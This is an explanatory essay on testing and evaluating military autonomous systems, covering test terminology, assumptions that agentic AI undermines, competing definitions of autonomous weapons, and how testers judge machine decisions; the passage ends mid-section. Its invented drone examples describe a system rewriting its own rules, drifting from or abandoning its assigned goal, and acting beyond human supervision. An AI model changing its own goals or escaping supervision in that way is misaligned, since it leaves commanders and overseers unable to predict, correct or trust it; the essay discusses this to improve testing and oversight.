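# Testing Military Autonomous Systems That Choose Their Own Actions

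## What military testing is meant to show, and what it assumes

Test and evaluation means gathering data on how military equipment behaves and judging that behaviour against stated criteria, usually before troops depend on it. The equipment may be a rifle, an aircraft or a planning program, and for most of the discipline's history a person has operated it. Armed forces now also buy autonomous systems, which carry out a delegated task without a person directing each step. Test methods developed for equipment that people operate are less suited to these systems.

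### Testing terms

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the specification of a field radio calls for a range of 30 kilometres, engineers verify the radio by measuring how far its signal carries. Validation means checking that a system does what its users need in the conditions of real use. The radio can meet its specification and still fail validation because soldiers in winter gloves cannot press its buttons. In *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) summarises verification as "did we build the thing right?" and validation as "did we build the right thing?"

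Testing and evaluation are separate activities. Testing produces data, such as twenty braking distances for a truck on wet gravel. Evaluation is a judgement based on that data, such as that the truck can safely drive in convoy. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish both from the decision to field a system. Whoever makes that decision, usually someone outside the test organisation, weighs the evaluation together with operational need, cost and schedule. For example, a commander short of trucks may accept one with mediocre brakes.

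A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to judge whether an observed behaviour was acceptable. A tester can check an altimeter by carrying it up a hill and comparing its reading with the surveyed height, which is the oracle. For a program that plans truck routes, the only oracle may be the opinion of an experienced driver, and a second driver may disagree.

Coverage is how much of the range of relevant situations or behaviours a set of tests has exercised. A team that drives a truck round the same dry track five hundred times learns how much the truck's performance varies between laps, but not how it handles mud. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for the department's own test teams, also warns about repeating one set of conditions. It distinguishes this kind of coverage from code coverage, the share of a program's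 source code that a test run executes. A team can execute nearly every line of code but test few of the conditions that the machine will meet.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing shows whether a system works as designed. Engineers and government test teams do it while the design can still change, often on single components or prototypes. Operational testing shows whether the system works when troops use it. A developmental test of a night sight might measure its resolution in a laboratory. In an operational test, a platoon would use the sight on a wet night, with other soldiers playing the enemy.

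The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires operational testers to use a version of the system that represents what the forces will receive. Trained operators must run it in conditions that include relevant extremes and the threats likely during the system's life. A senior official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, then reports on the result. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the report gives the Director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. This opinion covers particular items at a particular time, and it applies to the machines that troops later use only if those machines behave like the tested ones.

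Developmental and operational testing overlap in practice. Guidance from the Department of Defense (2023) calls for real operators to run whole missions in a controlled setting during developmental testing, so that testers find awkward controls and displays before operational testing begins. Operational testers also reuse developmental data where they judge it good enough. Under the 2024 instruction, they must recheck data they have already accepted, in case a later change to hardware or software has affected it.

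For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, while its 2025 guidebook deals mainly with developmental testing. The guidebook is advisory. The Department wrote it mainly for government teams that test independently of the manufacturer, and it covers only military systems that act physically and make decisions using machine learning or complex programmed rules. It excludes simple automatic devices, automated aids for human-operated equipment, and software that only advises people. The Department compiled the guidebook's list of difficulties by consulting testers and researchers, and left case studies for a later edition. The list is therefore good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but much weaker evidence of how often each problem occurs.

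### How a machine senses, decides and acts

The guidebook defines artificial intelligence (AI) as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. Machine learning is a branch of AI in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A camera system that learned to recognise tanks from thousands of labelled photographs uses machine learning. A route planner that applies hand-written rules to a road map is AI without machine learning, and a vehicle could be autonomous with no other AI on board. Autonomy describes what people have delegated to the machine, and AI is one way to carry it out.

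Big data is a loose term for collections of data too large, fast-growing or varied for people to sort by hand. Learning systems need large collections for training, and the Department of Defense warns that labelling them by hand is slow and often inadequate. Trials of such systems also produce records from many subsystems in different formats, and the 2024 instruction lists big-data analytics among the methods operational testers should use.

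Military writers describe how a machine gets from sensing to acting with the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which they borrow from the American strategist John Boyd. Boyd was writing about combat between people, and held that the side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage. The guidebook applies the same four stages to machines.

In an invented example of the loop, a commander orders an unarmed reconnaissance drone to find a grey pickup truck in a valley and follow it. An operator watches the drone's camera feed over a radio link, but the link fails before the drone finds the truck. The designers left the drone to continue the task if it can, rather than programming it to fly home when the link fails. Its software plans a new search route that no person has seen.

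- Observe: the camera, the satellite navigation and the radio receiver turn physical signals into digital ones, including the absence of any signal from the operator.
- Orient: the software sets these against its map, its orders and its stored model of the world. It classes a shape under some trees as probably not the truck, and registers the link as lost.
- Decide: a planning program scores several possible routes by fuel, time and the chance of finding the truck, and selects one through a side valley.
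- Act: the drone turns, the camera sends new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

Observing and acting involve the physical world, but orienting and deciding take place entirely in software, so testers can feed the software simulated pictures and try far more situations than they could ever fly. Testing the stages separately can mislead, however, because an error at one stage passes to the next. A camera slightly out of adjustment can lead the software to mistake another pickup for the right one, and a planner that works perfectly will then send the drone after the wrong vehicle. The Department of Defense warns that an assembled system can fail even when every component works, and that testers who give each component ideal inputs will overrate the whole system.

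Richard and colleagues point out that the loop follows a single decision-maker through a sequence, and leaves out the boundaries of authority and the interactions between levels of command. It accounts for how the drone came to choose the side valley, but it doesn't cover whether anyone had authorised the drone to fly there. A tester would need to establish whether the flight was authorised before calling the choice acceptable.

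### What the operator used to supply

The guidebook's main claim is that a key difficulty in testing autonomous systems is that no human operator is in continuous control. The machine has to sense, decide and act by itself in whatever weather, terrain and enemy action it meets. With a crewed aircraft, testers established how the aircraft flew and left it to the pilot to notice that a storm was closing in or that the convoy below was friendly.

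Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works under contract to the Pentagon, wrote in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* that testers had traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety, both on the test range and in the field. In autonomous systems, complex software makes many of the routine decisions that operators would otherwise make. That software probably still contains serious bugs during developmental testing, which makes the trials more dangerous.

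By 2025 the Department of Defense was describing the same change as a transfer of responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Operators spend years learning to avoid the risks of their equipment. Designers and developers now have to build that knowledge into the machine, and testers have to show that it is there.

The people who write plans for using a weapon leave many assumptions unwritten because they can count on trained readers to fill them in. The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool while avoiding the objects around it. Engineers may write that the arm shall not contact objects and also that it shall grasp the tool. A person would see that the tool is an exception, but read literally, the two requirements contradict each other, and no arm could pass a test of both.

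Operators also found uses for equipment that its designers had not planned. The GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was designed for static targets such as buildings, but aircrews worked out techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it when they needed to. An autonomous system will face similar changes of use, and the Department expects that testers will do most of the work of proving it can handle them.

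Human operators are an imperfect safeguard. The Department acknowledges that, even with highly trained operators, accidents with its systems kill several people and destroy millions of dollars' worth of equipment every year. A machine might do better, but an operator's training records and years of service are evidence of competence, and none of that evidence carries over to software.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

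No test programme tries everything, so testers observe a sample of a system's behaviour and infer how it will behave in the field. That inference depends on assumptions, which Richard and colleagues set out to identify for agentic AI in command and control. Agentic AI systems pursue an assigned goal by choosing their own steps, and command and control is the work of directing forces in a mission.

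They screened 26 documents on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and drew 240 testing practices from them. A practice counted only if the document gave enough detail to identify what the testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. For each method the researchers then noted what it takes for granted about the system under test, keeping an assumption only where the description stated it or directly implied it. About a dozen interviews, with people whom the researchers largely knew personally, helped them to interpret the results. The eight assumptions are these:

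1. Testers can describe the relevant behaviour in advance and divide it into classes, so that one case can stand for many.
2. Testers can specify the system's inputs when they design the test.
3. The platforms, services and tools that the system connects to form a known set before deployment, and the set stays representative.
4. Repeated trials under the same conditions are independent samples of one stable process.
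5. A test result remains good evidence until somebody declares a change to the system.
6. The objective by which testers judge the system stays fixed from test design through execution.
7. A component's behaviour in isolation is a reliable guide to its behaviour in the assembled system, and the parts and their specified interactions explain the whole.
8. A human operator understands the system well enough, and has the awareness, authority and time, to prevent unacceptable behaviour.

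The researchers group the first three under specifiability and the next three under stability. They call the seventh composability and the eighth supervisability. They argue that agentic systems weaken all eight, which undermines the reasoning that connects a test result to a claim about the system in service. A programme can then complete every required test and record every result correctly, and still have little basis for predicting what the system will do in the field.

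The list of assumptions behind written test methods is reasonably well grounded in 240 practices, although another team might have divided the assumptions differently. The claim that agentic systems undermine these assumptions is mainly an inference. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, and most of the relevant literature they read dates from before armed forces began to deploy such systems. They also worked from public documents, and classified programmes or the unwritten know-how of people who run test ranges may already have closed some of the gaps.

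The two sources also differ in the systems they cover. Richard and colleagues are concerned with software that maintains a picture of the battlefield or proposes plans to a commander, and they exclude narrow rule-based systems and older forms of machine learning. The 2025 guidebook covers those older systems but excludes much of the software Richard and colleagues discuss, because it does not act physically. The invented drone has features of both kinds of system. It flies, as the guidebook's machines do, but it also builds its own plan towards a goal, and the eight assumptions apply directly to that planning. A drone that flew home by a fixed rule whenever its radio failed would be much less of a problem for a tester.

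A test programme can still work when an operator can no longer control the weapon. Many guided missiles cannot be recalled after launch, and armed forces have tested them for decades. Such a missile does not meet the eighth assumption, but it does so little, over so short a flight, that the other seven hold fairly well. The drone loses its operator just when its software starts to compose a route that nobody specified, which strains the first assumption as well as the eighth.

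## Autonomy, agency and self-determination in machines

The difficulty of testing the reconnaissance drone depends on which decisions its designers have left to its software. People call it "autonomy" when the drone picks a route through a side valley, but they would also use that word if it had the far greater freedom to drop the search for the truck because something else looked more important. Testers need more precise terms, because each freedom leaves a different thing that they can't settle before the trial.

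### Two meanings of autonomy

In moral philosophy, autonomous people govern their own conduct. They act on principles they have chosen, so others can hold them responsible for what they do. Engineers use the word in a less demanding sense. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes a 2013 passage in which Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, draws this contrast. For Roff, a machine is autonomous if it can act without anyone immediately directing the action. A torpedo that steers itself after launch is autonomous in this sense, though nobody would hold it responsible for sinking a ship.

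The word "agency" is ambiguous in the same way. Lundgren and Wood reserve it for beings that can take responsibility for genuine choices, which rules out every existing machine, while computer scientists apply it to ordinary programs. For testing, agency can mean the capacity to pursue a given goal by choosing the means and acting on the environment, with no implication about blame. Lundgren and Wood also hold that machines never make decisions and only execute processes. They may be right, but this is of little help to a tester. When a program scores six routes and flies one of them, someone still has to establish whether it selected the route well.

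In a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (2015), a NATO volume on defence policy, Andrew Williams argues that autonomy depends on the task, the surroundings and the people still involved, so it is not a property of the machine alone. A Predator drone has nobody on board but relies on a large ground crew, so only the aircraft is unmanned. Williams would rather speak of a system with autonomous functions than an "autonomous system". This is sensible advice for test teams, who can then examine navigation, target recognition and firing separately.

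Williams's distinction between "automatic" and "autonomous" is less convincing because it relies on predictability, which matters a great deal to testers but is separate from how much people have delegated. Williams describes an automatic machine as one that follows fixed rules, and an autonomous machine as one that will not always produce the same output from the same inputs and conditions. But a route planner with no randomness always gives the same output for the same inputs and still chooses the route, and a gate that opens on the roll of a die is unpredictable but chooses nothing. Williams partly concedes the point in a footnote, accepting that a process with known probabilities might count as a very complicated automatic one.

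### The weak notion of agency

The best-known account of software agents comes from Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*. Under what they call the weak notion of agency, a hardware or software system is an agent if it has four properties:

- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
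- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- Pro-activeness: it pursues goals and takes the initiative, instead of only responding to events.
- Social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.

This definition of an agent is easy to meet. Wooldridge and Jennings suggest picturing an agent as something like a process running on a UNIX computer, and their list of properties does not include understanding, learning or responsibility. The reconnaissance drone meets the definition as long as it can communicate by radio.

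Pro-activeness is the hardest of the four to define precisely. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), *COMP310 Chapter 2*, describe it as "generating and attempting to achieve goals". These goals might be steps towards one that a person assigned or entirely new purposes, and a tester would treat the two very differently.

Systems also differ in what starts their behaviour. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) observes that most current AI agents wait for an external trigger, such as a request, an event or a schedule, before carrying out long and sophisticated plans, and therefore classes them as more reactive than proactive. This is a theorist's characterisation, not a survey result, but the distinction matters for testing because if a system decides for itself when to begin, the tester must also judge the occasions when it did nothing.

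### A ladder from fixed responses to self-chosen ends

A machine's freedom to choose its actions can be divided into five levels: giving fixed responses, choosing how to reach a goal, choosing subgoals, changing its own rules, and changing its own final goals. Williams describes an earlier scale, drawn up by a NATO industry group in 2004, with four levels: remote control, pre-programmed behaviour, goal-directed behaviour without learning, and learning systems that modify their own rules. The group placed nearly all unmanned aircraft of the time on the two lowest levels, and its scale had no level for machines that change their final goals.

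A drone with a fixed response flies home whenever its radio fails. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, describes a thermostat, which switches the heating on at one temperature and off at another, as automated but not autonomous. A tester of such a system can write down both the trigger and the correct reaction before the trial, even though the weather and the enemy remain uncertain.

A system begins to choose its own means when its designers set the task and its stages but leave the method open. For example, a drone must search a valley and then follow a truck, but its software picks the route. The tester can no longer specify the sequence of actions in advance, so there is no prescribed flight to compare with the real one. The drone must still achieve the required result, which is to find the right truck and have enough fuel left to get back.

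Suppose instead that the order is only to find the truck and follow it. The drone might first climb until its radio link returns, or watch the only fuel station in the district. When a machine chooses subgoals like these, testers lose their intermediate checkpoints. They cannot predict which places the drone will visit, which other systems it will use or how long a run will last.

How hard an autonomous system is to test depends on where its subgoals come from. The chess-playing robot that Sifakis discusses chooses among strategies, each tied to a subgoal in a structured set. If its designers wrote the whole set, a tester can list the subgoals and try each one. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) quotes Canada's defence department describing autonomous systems that "independently compose and select among" courses of action.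 A tester has no such list for a system that composes its own options.

On all the rungs so far, the machine serves a goal that a person gave it, under fixed rules. On the next rung, the goal still comes from a person, but the machine can change its own rules. For example, the drone might start the day reporting a truck whenever its recognition score exceeds 0.8. After several false alarms, its software raises the threshold to 0.9, and at dusk the drone begins to miss real trucks. The tester can no longer count on the same situation producing the same response, and trial results describe the drone only as it was when tested. Established methods treat a result as valid until somebody declares a change, but nobody declares the changes that the software makes itself.

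At the NATO group's highest level, learning machines could rewrite their rules only within an overarching set that they could not change. This was a partial remedy, since testers could at least try to check the overarching rules.

On the last rung, the machine changes its own goal. The drone abandons the truck to watch a bridge because its software now rates the bridge as more important. The tester can no longer fix the standard of success, since the flight failed by the original order but may have gone very well by the drone's revised goal. This rung also includes goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned objective that nobody designed or ordered. It does not include a change of mission made by a person. Lundgren and Wood imagine overseers switching an armed drone from reconnaissance to strike in mid-flight, but this is not self-determination because the drone did not choose the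 new goal.

Self-determination in a machine is the capacity to change the rules or goals it acts on without a person doing so. Only the last two rungs of the ladder meet this definition. This capacity has little to do with sophistication. A planner that composes a thousand-step operation with an unchanging program has none, while a thermostat that adjusts its own settings to the household's habits has a little. The ladder is not strictly cumulative, since the thermostat changes a rule without choosing a subgoal.

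For the same reason, one rung will rarely describe a whole machine. Williams reports that a US Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2012 that a system can operate at several levels of autonomy during the same stage of a mission. A drone might choose how to reach its destination, revise its own rules for recognising targets, and fire only as a fixed response to a human command. Testers would do better to assign a rung to each function.

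Roff's database of 284 weapon systems, compiled from public sources, gives some evidence of how autonomous deployed weapons were a decade ago. It covers the main manufacturers in Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that Roff coded each system on about 20 capabilities and grouped the capabilities into three indices: self-mobility, self-direction (which concerned target identification) and self-determination. Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, but few if any had the capabilities in the third.

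Roff's self-determination index covered goal setting, planning and communication, so it included much that the ladder counts only as choosing means. Almost no weapons scored on it, which suggests that weapons that set their own ends were very rare or absent in 2016. The index is weaker evidence about weapons that learn. Roff saw a demand for systems that could adapt and update their plans while deployed, and public data from 2016 cannot show how far armed forces have moved in that direction since.

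### Broad definitions of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's definition leaves out most distinctions between levels of autonomy. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and could override it. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly defines these weapons by autonomy in their "critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view and find it among governments, campaigners and scholars.

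The definition depends heavily on what "select" means. According to Conn, Roff complained that it is unclear whether selecting includes detecting. If a person detects the target and the machine only picks it out again, the machine's task is much easier, and so is testing it. The Red Cross removes this ambiguity by stating that selection covers searching, detecting, identifying and tracking.

Diplomats met a similar difficulty in the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute in 2025 over whether the definition should require a weapon to "identify" a target as well as select and engage it. Including the word narrows the class of weapons covered, because a weapon must then perform all three functions. The group's December draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), includes it and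 also provides that a weapon can qualify even when a person has set the parameters of its targets.

The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report includes an agreed characterisation of these weapons. According to Lundgren and Wood, the agreed wording largely follows the American definition and adds that the weapon can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life.

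All of these definitions can put a weapon with one fixed targeting rule in the same category as one that rewrites its rules in flight. Lundgren and Wood accept that such broad definitions are useful for stating basic principles, but think they are too coarse for almost everything else.

### Demanding definitions

Some definitions are much stricter. In a 2017 document, the UK Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It also said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The Ministry has since replaced the document, and its 2022 doctrine is less strict about the definition.

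Taddeo and Blanchard, who compared twelve official definitions, were among the critics of the British wording. They argued that it referred to abilities that AI did not have and was very unlikely to gain, so Britain could acquire ever more autonomous weapons while truthfully denying that it had any. The first part of that argument is now weaker because, as Ferreira notes, AI agents read instructions, revise plans and check their own progress. Whether they "understand" a commander's intent depends on whether the word refers to performance or to something behind it, and a tester can measure only performance.

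Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition is demanding in another way, because it turns on how the machine changes. They borrow two terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders. An internal state is the condition a machine is in at a given moment, such as "searching" or "following". A transition rule determines which state comes next. In symbols:

s′ = f(s, x)

The rule f takes the current state s and the latest input x and gives the next state s′. When a drone sees the truck and switches from searching to following, it changes s but still uses the same f. It would change f if it altered what triggers that switch.

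Taddeo and Blanchard define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal in changing surroundings, without another agent's direct intervention. It may also have some ability to change the transition rules that govern those states. People must deploy it to exert physical force against a person or object, and it must be able to identify, select or attack the target by itself. Autonomy is separate from human control under this definition, so a person can closely supervise a fully autonomous weapon.

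The line between states and rules is not firm, because a mathematician can always treat f as part of a larger state and the learning procedure as the fixed rule. Floridi and Sanders allow for this by defining their terms relative to a chosen level of description. Taddeo and Blanchard, however, give the weights of a neural network (the numbers that learning adjusts) as an example of an internal state. On that reading, a network that learns changes only its state, although learning was supposed to be the typical change of rules. A tester can settle this in practice by counting as a rule whatever the developers kept fixed during the trials. If a rule then changes in use, the trial results describe a different machine from the one in use.

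### Can a definition settle the testing question?

Some of Lundgren and Wood's objections to this definition concern which systems and attacks it covers. The restriction to physical force leaves out jamming and cyberattacks. Because the definition depends on the purpose of deployment, a missile-armed drone stops being an autonomous weapon whenever it flies a pure reconnaissance mission, and a self-driving car becomes one when an insurgent rams a gate with it. The definition also excludes broken weapons, because a weapon must be "able" to do certain things. The American wording has the same fault. These are fair points that a lawyer drafting a treaty would have to address.

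Lundgren and Wood's main objection to including self-change in the definition of "autonomous weapon" concerns testing. Armed forces must test a weapon before they field it, and a system that learns in use and may alter its own program "almost certainly" cannot undergo the necessary tests. Under that definition, no autonomous weapon could ever pass, so anyone who accepts it has accepted a ban before examining any machine. Lundgren and Wood want a definition that leaves such questions open. Their argument also has a legal side, which belongs with the decision to use a weapon.

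The second step of this argument is an empirical claim about test methods, which Lundgren and Wood support only by citing other writers. But the logic is sound, and it is a strong argument against any definition that requires a system to change itself. The clearest example is China's 2018 position paper, which describes a weapon that is hard to imagine passing any test. It listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, that it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and that it learns in ways "exceeding human expectations".

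Taddeo and Blanchard have a better defence than Lundgren and Wood allow against the charge that their definition makes every autonomous weapon untestable. The words "may also be endowed" make rule-changing optional, and Taddeo and Blanchard state that both rule-based and learning systems qualify as autonomous. A drone that moves from searching to following under an unchanging program meets their minimum, and testers can keep that program fixed. The charge therefore fails on the most natural reading of the definition. It could succeed only if "internal states" includes learned weights, a reading that the neural-network example allows.

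Lundgren and Wood's objection to the word "agent" is weaker still. They argue that agency implies responsibility, so the definition would apply only to science fiction. But Taddeo and Blanchard take the term from computer science, where it does not imply responsibility. Lundgren and Wood themselves insist on separating the engineer's sense of autonomy from the philosopher's, and there is no obvious reason not to make the same distinction for agency.

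The demanding view also has arguments in its favour. Taddeo and Blanchard found that only two of the twelve official definitions, the French and the Chinese, mentioned learning. They thought this a serious omission, because the capacity to adapt makes a weapon's behaviour hard to predict. They cite a UN research institute's observation that a system which keeps learning is no longer the system that was verified before deployment. An unwelcome consequence also doesn't make a definition wrong. If some class of weapon really is untestable, a definition should be able to identify it. Lundgren and Wood grant that the right definition may sometimes influence the debate that follows, but they would choose a neutral alternative where a reasonable one exists.

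Lundgren and Wood propose such an alternative. Their base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, if working properly and once activated, can "identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input". Users then add modules for whatever matters to them, such as the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, or whether the system learns in use. This is probably the best arrangement for testers, provided they add the modules, because the base definition alone would allow the same test programme for weapons that learn and weapons that don't. Lundgren and Wood also leave the "level" for users to specify, which testers could do by assigning one to each function.

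### Five cases

The definitions give different results when applied to particular weapons. Some of the results below come from the sources that set out the definitions, and the rest follow from the wording.

| Case | Place on the ladder | US Department of Defense | UK wording of 2017 | Taddeo and Blanchard | Lundgren and Wood, base definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Fixed response | Yes, read broadly | No | No | Arguable |
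| Anti-radiation missile | Fixed response or limited choice of means | Yes | No | Borderline | Yes |
| Combat dog | Learns and has ends of its own | Yes, read literally | Doubtful | No | No |
| Armed drone that learns in flight | Change of own rules | Yes | Only if it grasps intent | Yes | Yes, with learning as a module |
| Language-model planner | Choice of subgoals | Only as part of a weapon | Possibly | Only as part of a weapon | Only as part of a weapon |

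Lundgren and Wood say that the standard view counts landmines as autonomous weapons, since a mine goes off without further human involvement. Taddeo and Blanchard class the mine as merely automatic, because a footstep causes the explosion and the mine pursues no goal. Whether mines qualify is also less certain if a weapon must "identify" its target, because a pressure plate hardly identifies anybody. Testers can easily check a mine's mechanism, but accounting for who might step on it is harder, and levels of autonomy don't measure that.

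An anti-radiation missile homes in on an enemy radar's signals. Armed forces have had such missiles for decades, and the standard view counts them as autonomous. Under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, whether they are autonomous depends on their design. A missile that only steers towards a live signal is close to purely reactive, but one that stores the radar's position and keeps flying towards it after the crew switches the radar off is acting partly on its own internal state.

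Lundgren and Wood added the words "machine-based" because of the combat dog. A trained dog can pick out and attack a person without further orders, so read literally, the American definition covers both dogs and human soldiers. Williams had met the same problem during a study in 2013 and 2014, when computer scientists at its workshops proposed mentioning computer programming in definitions to exclude animals. The dog also has more self-determination than any machine in the table, and its handlers rely on training, experience and a leash to control it.

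The drone that learns in flight meets the broad definitions because it selects and engages targets, but these definitions don't take its learning into account. A programme office that used only these definitions could give it the same test plan as an anti-radiation missile. The office could identify the difference by also applying Taddeo and Blanchard's optional clause or Lundgren and Wood's module.

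A language-model planner is software that reads a commander's order, breaks it into tasks and assigns them to units. If it only advises, it is not a weapon under any of these definitions. If its output goes straight to a gun that fires without anyone's approval, the combined system meets the broad definitions. Lundgren and Wood worry that the standard view also covers a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them tailored propaganda, since it too selects and engages targets.

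A planner's level of autonomy is the same whether or not it is armed. It sets its own subgoals, so testers cannot list them in advance. Some planners may also keep notes from one operation and read them in the next. A planner's behaviour can then change even though the developers have frozen the underlying model, and testers would have to treat the notes as part of the rules that determine its behaviour.

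## Judging decisions that have no single right answer

Once testers know which choices a machine makes for itself, they have to judge whether it makes them well. A missile trial is easy to judge, because different engineers can measure how far from the target the missile landed, compare the distance with the specification, and reach the same verdict. A choice of route is harder to judge. Suppose the reconnaissance drone, with its radio link down, can look for the truck from a ridge, where it sees further, or from the side valley, where the enemy is less likely to spot it. One experienced officer might prefer the ridge and another the valley, and both could give good reasons.

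Software testers have no agreed way to judge whether such choices are correct, which they call the oracle problem. Richard and colleagues suggest that testers of agentic systems define a range of permissible behaviour instead of looking for one correct answer. The hard part is deciding where that range ends, although some choices, such as flying into a hillside, are plainly wrong.

### Requirements without a pass mark

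Testers usually take their pass criteria from written requirements. If a drone tracking a truck must "avoid undue risk", no flight can clearly fail, because the phrase doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or whether it means risk to the drone, the mission or people on the ground. Engineers could instead require the drone to stay 500 metres from any known anti-aircraft gun, which a tester can check. But the drone might then lose the truck while avoiding an abandoned gun, and it could pass the test while flying low over a gun that nobody had reported.

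According to the Department of Defense, engineers who try to specify autonomous behaviour often write too much or too little. Some write so much detail that the designer of the autonomy has nothing left to decide, yet they still leave loopholes. For example, a list of objects to avoid cannot include everything that might turn up. Others strike out almost everything about autonomy as untestable and keep only a broad statement of purpose, which gives the designer too little to work from. Specifying autonomy is difficult because behaviour that is right in some circumstances is wrong in others. A complete requirement would have to describe those circumstances, and nobody knows them all in advance.

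Ethical requirements have the same weakness. The Department wants its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, but acknowledges that it has no established standards for testing any of the five.

### Recording how a machine decided

In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) describe an approach developed at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They argue that mission results alone cannot show how good a machine's decisions are, because there are far too many combinations of inputs, memory contents and missions to test. Testers also need to know why the machine acted as it did.

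The approach divides a decision into perception, reasoning and selection. All three stages use a world model, which is the machine's stored information about its surroundings and its own condition. To find out which stage went wrong, testers need to record:

- the sensor outputs that reach the perception software
- how the world model changes in response, and how quickly
- the conclusions and possible courses of action that the software derives
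- the action it selects

Testers need their own record of what was really there, such as the true position of every vehicle on the range, to compare with the machine's world model. This comparison is difficult because the machine's model may look nothing like a person's, and the information that matters most to a human operator may not be what the software relies on most.

Sparrow and colleagues define a bad choice as one that conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the machine understood the situation completely and correctly. The definition is useful because it separates poor judgement from poor information. The oracle problem remains, though, because someone still has to state the priorities clearly enough to show that a choice conflicts with them.

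The stages matter because errors at different stages can lead to the same outcome but need different repairs. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. Before the investigation had finished, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible explanations. The software might have made an error of perception, either by classifying the pedestrian as a harmless object such as a plastic bag or by putting them in the wrong place. It might have made an error of reasoning by predicting that they would be clear of the road in time. Or it might have detected the danger and left the response to the safety driver, because its designers knew that such alarms were usually false.

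A machine can also reason well from an incomplete world model. A car whose model includes only wheel grip may brake badly on ice, even if the model is accurate. Engineers might have to add a temperature sensor, since better software could not supply the missing data.

Sometimes no better choice was available. Tesla's driver-assistance system relied on a radar that gave many false alarms for stationary objects, so its designers made it ignore those objects and left the driver to watch for real obstacles. Two Teslas then ran into parked fire engines. The software probably worked as intended, and a more cautious setting would have made cars brake for no reason. Before calling such a decision bad, a tester has to find out whether engineers could fix the fault, reduce it only by making something else worse, or do nothing about it with those sensors.

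Sparrow and colleagues name two hazards of moving decisions from people to machines, besides the loss of operators' common sense. The machines may decide too quickly, or too far away, for people to supervise them. Machines with the same design and training are also likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment, across a whole force.

A bad decision matters more when many machines run the same software. A tired pilot who mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier makes that mistake alone, but a hundred drones with the same software could all make it at once, and an enemy who discovered the weakness could trigger it deliberately. These hazards are predictions based on how the machines are built, and Sparrow and colleagues did not measure how often they occur. They also acknowledged that researchers could assess decisions in particular scenarios but had no general theory of decision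 quality.

### Standards borrowed from people and rules

Without such a theory, testers have to borrow standards from elsewhere. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), also from the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends starting with the methods that armed forces use to certify people.

One way to judge such decisions is to use a panel of experts. When instructors certify a military tactician, they assess how the student understands the problem and whether the reasoning is sound. If a decision looks odd, they ask the student to explain it, because they can predict how the student will perform elsewhere better from the reasons than from one result. A panel could assess a machine this way only if the machine's software exposes its reasons. The panel might also reject a good plan because no person would have thought of it.

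Experts also disagree, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how often they do so in a civilian setting. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs from a test in which AI agents handled requests from simulated airline and shop customers. They agreed in 84% of cases on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had complied with a written policy that both had read. After they met to align their criteria, agreement on compliance rose to 74%, though much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. The study had only two labellers, but military orders are unlikely to be easier to interpret than an airline's refund policy.

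Testers can replace opinion with a human performance standard, which requires the machine to do at least as well as a trained operator. The Department of Defense recommends such standards where they exist. A new kind of task may not have one, and some standards still depend on an instructor's judgement.

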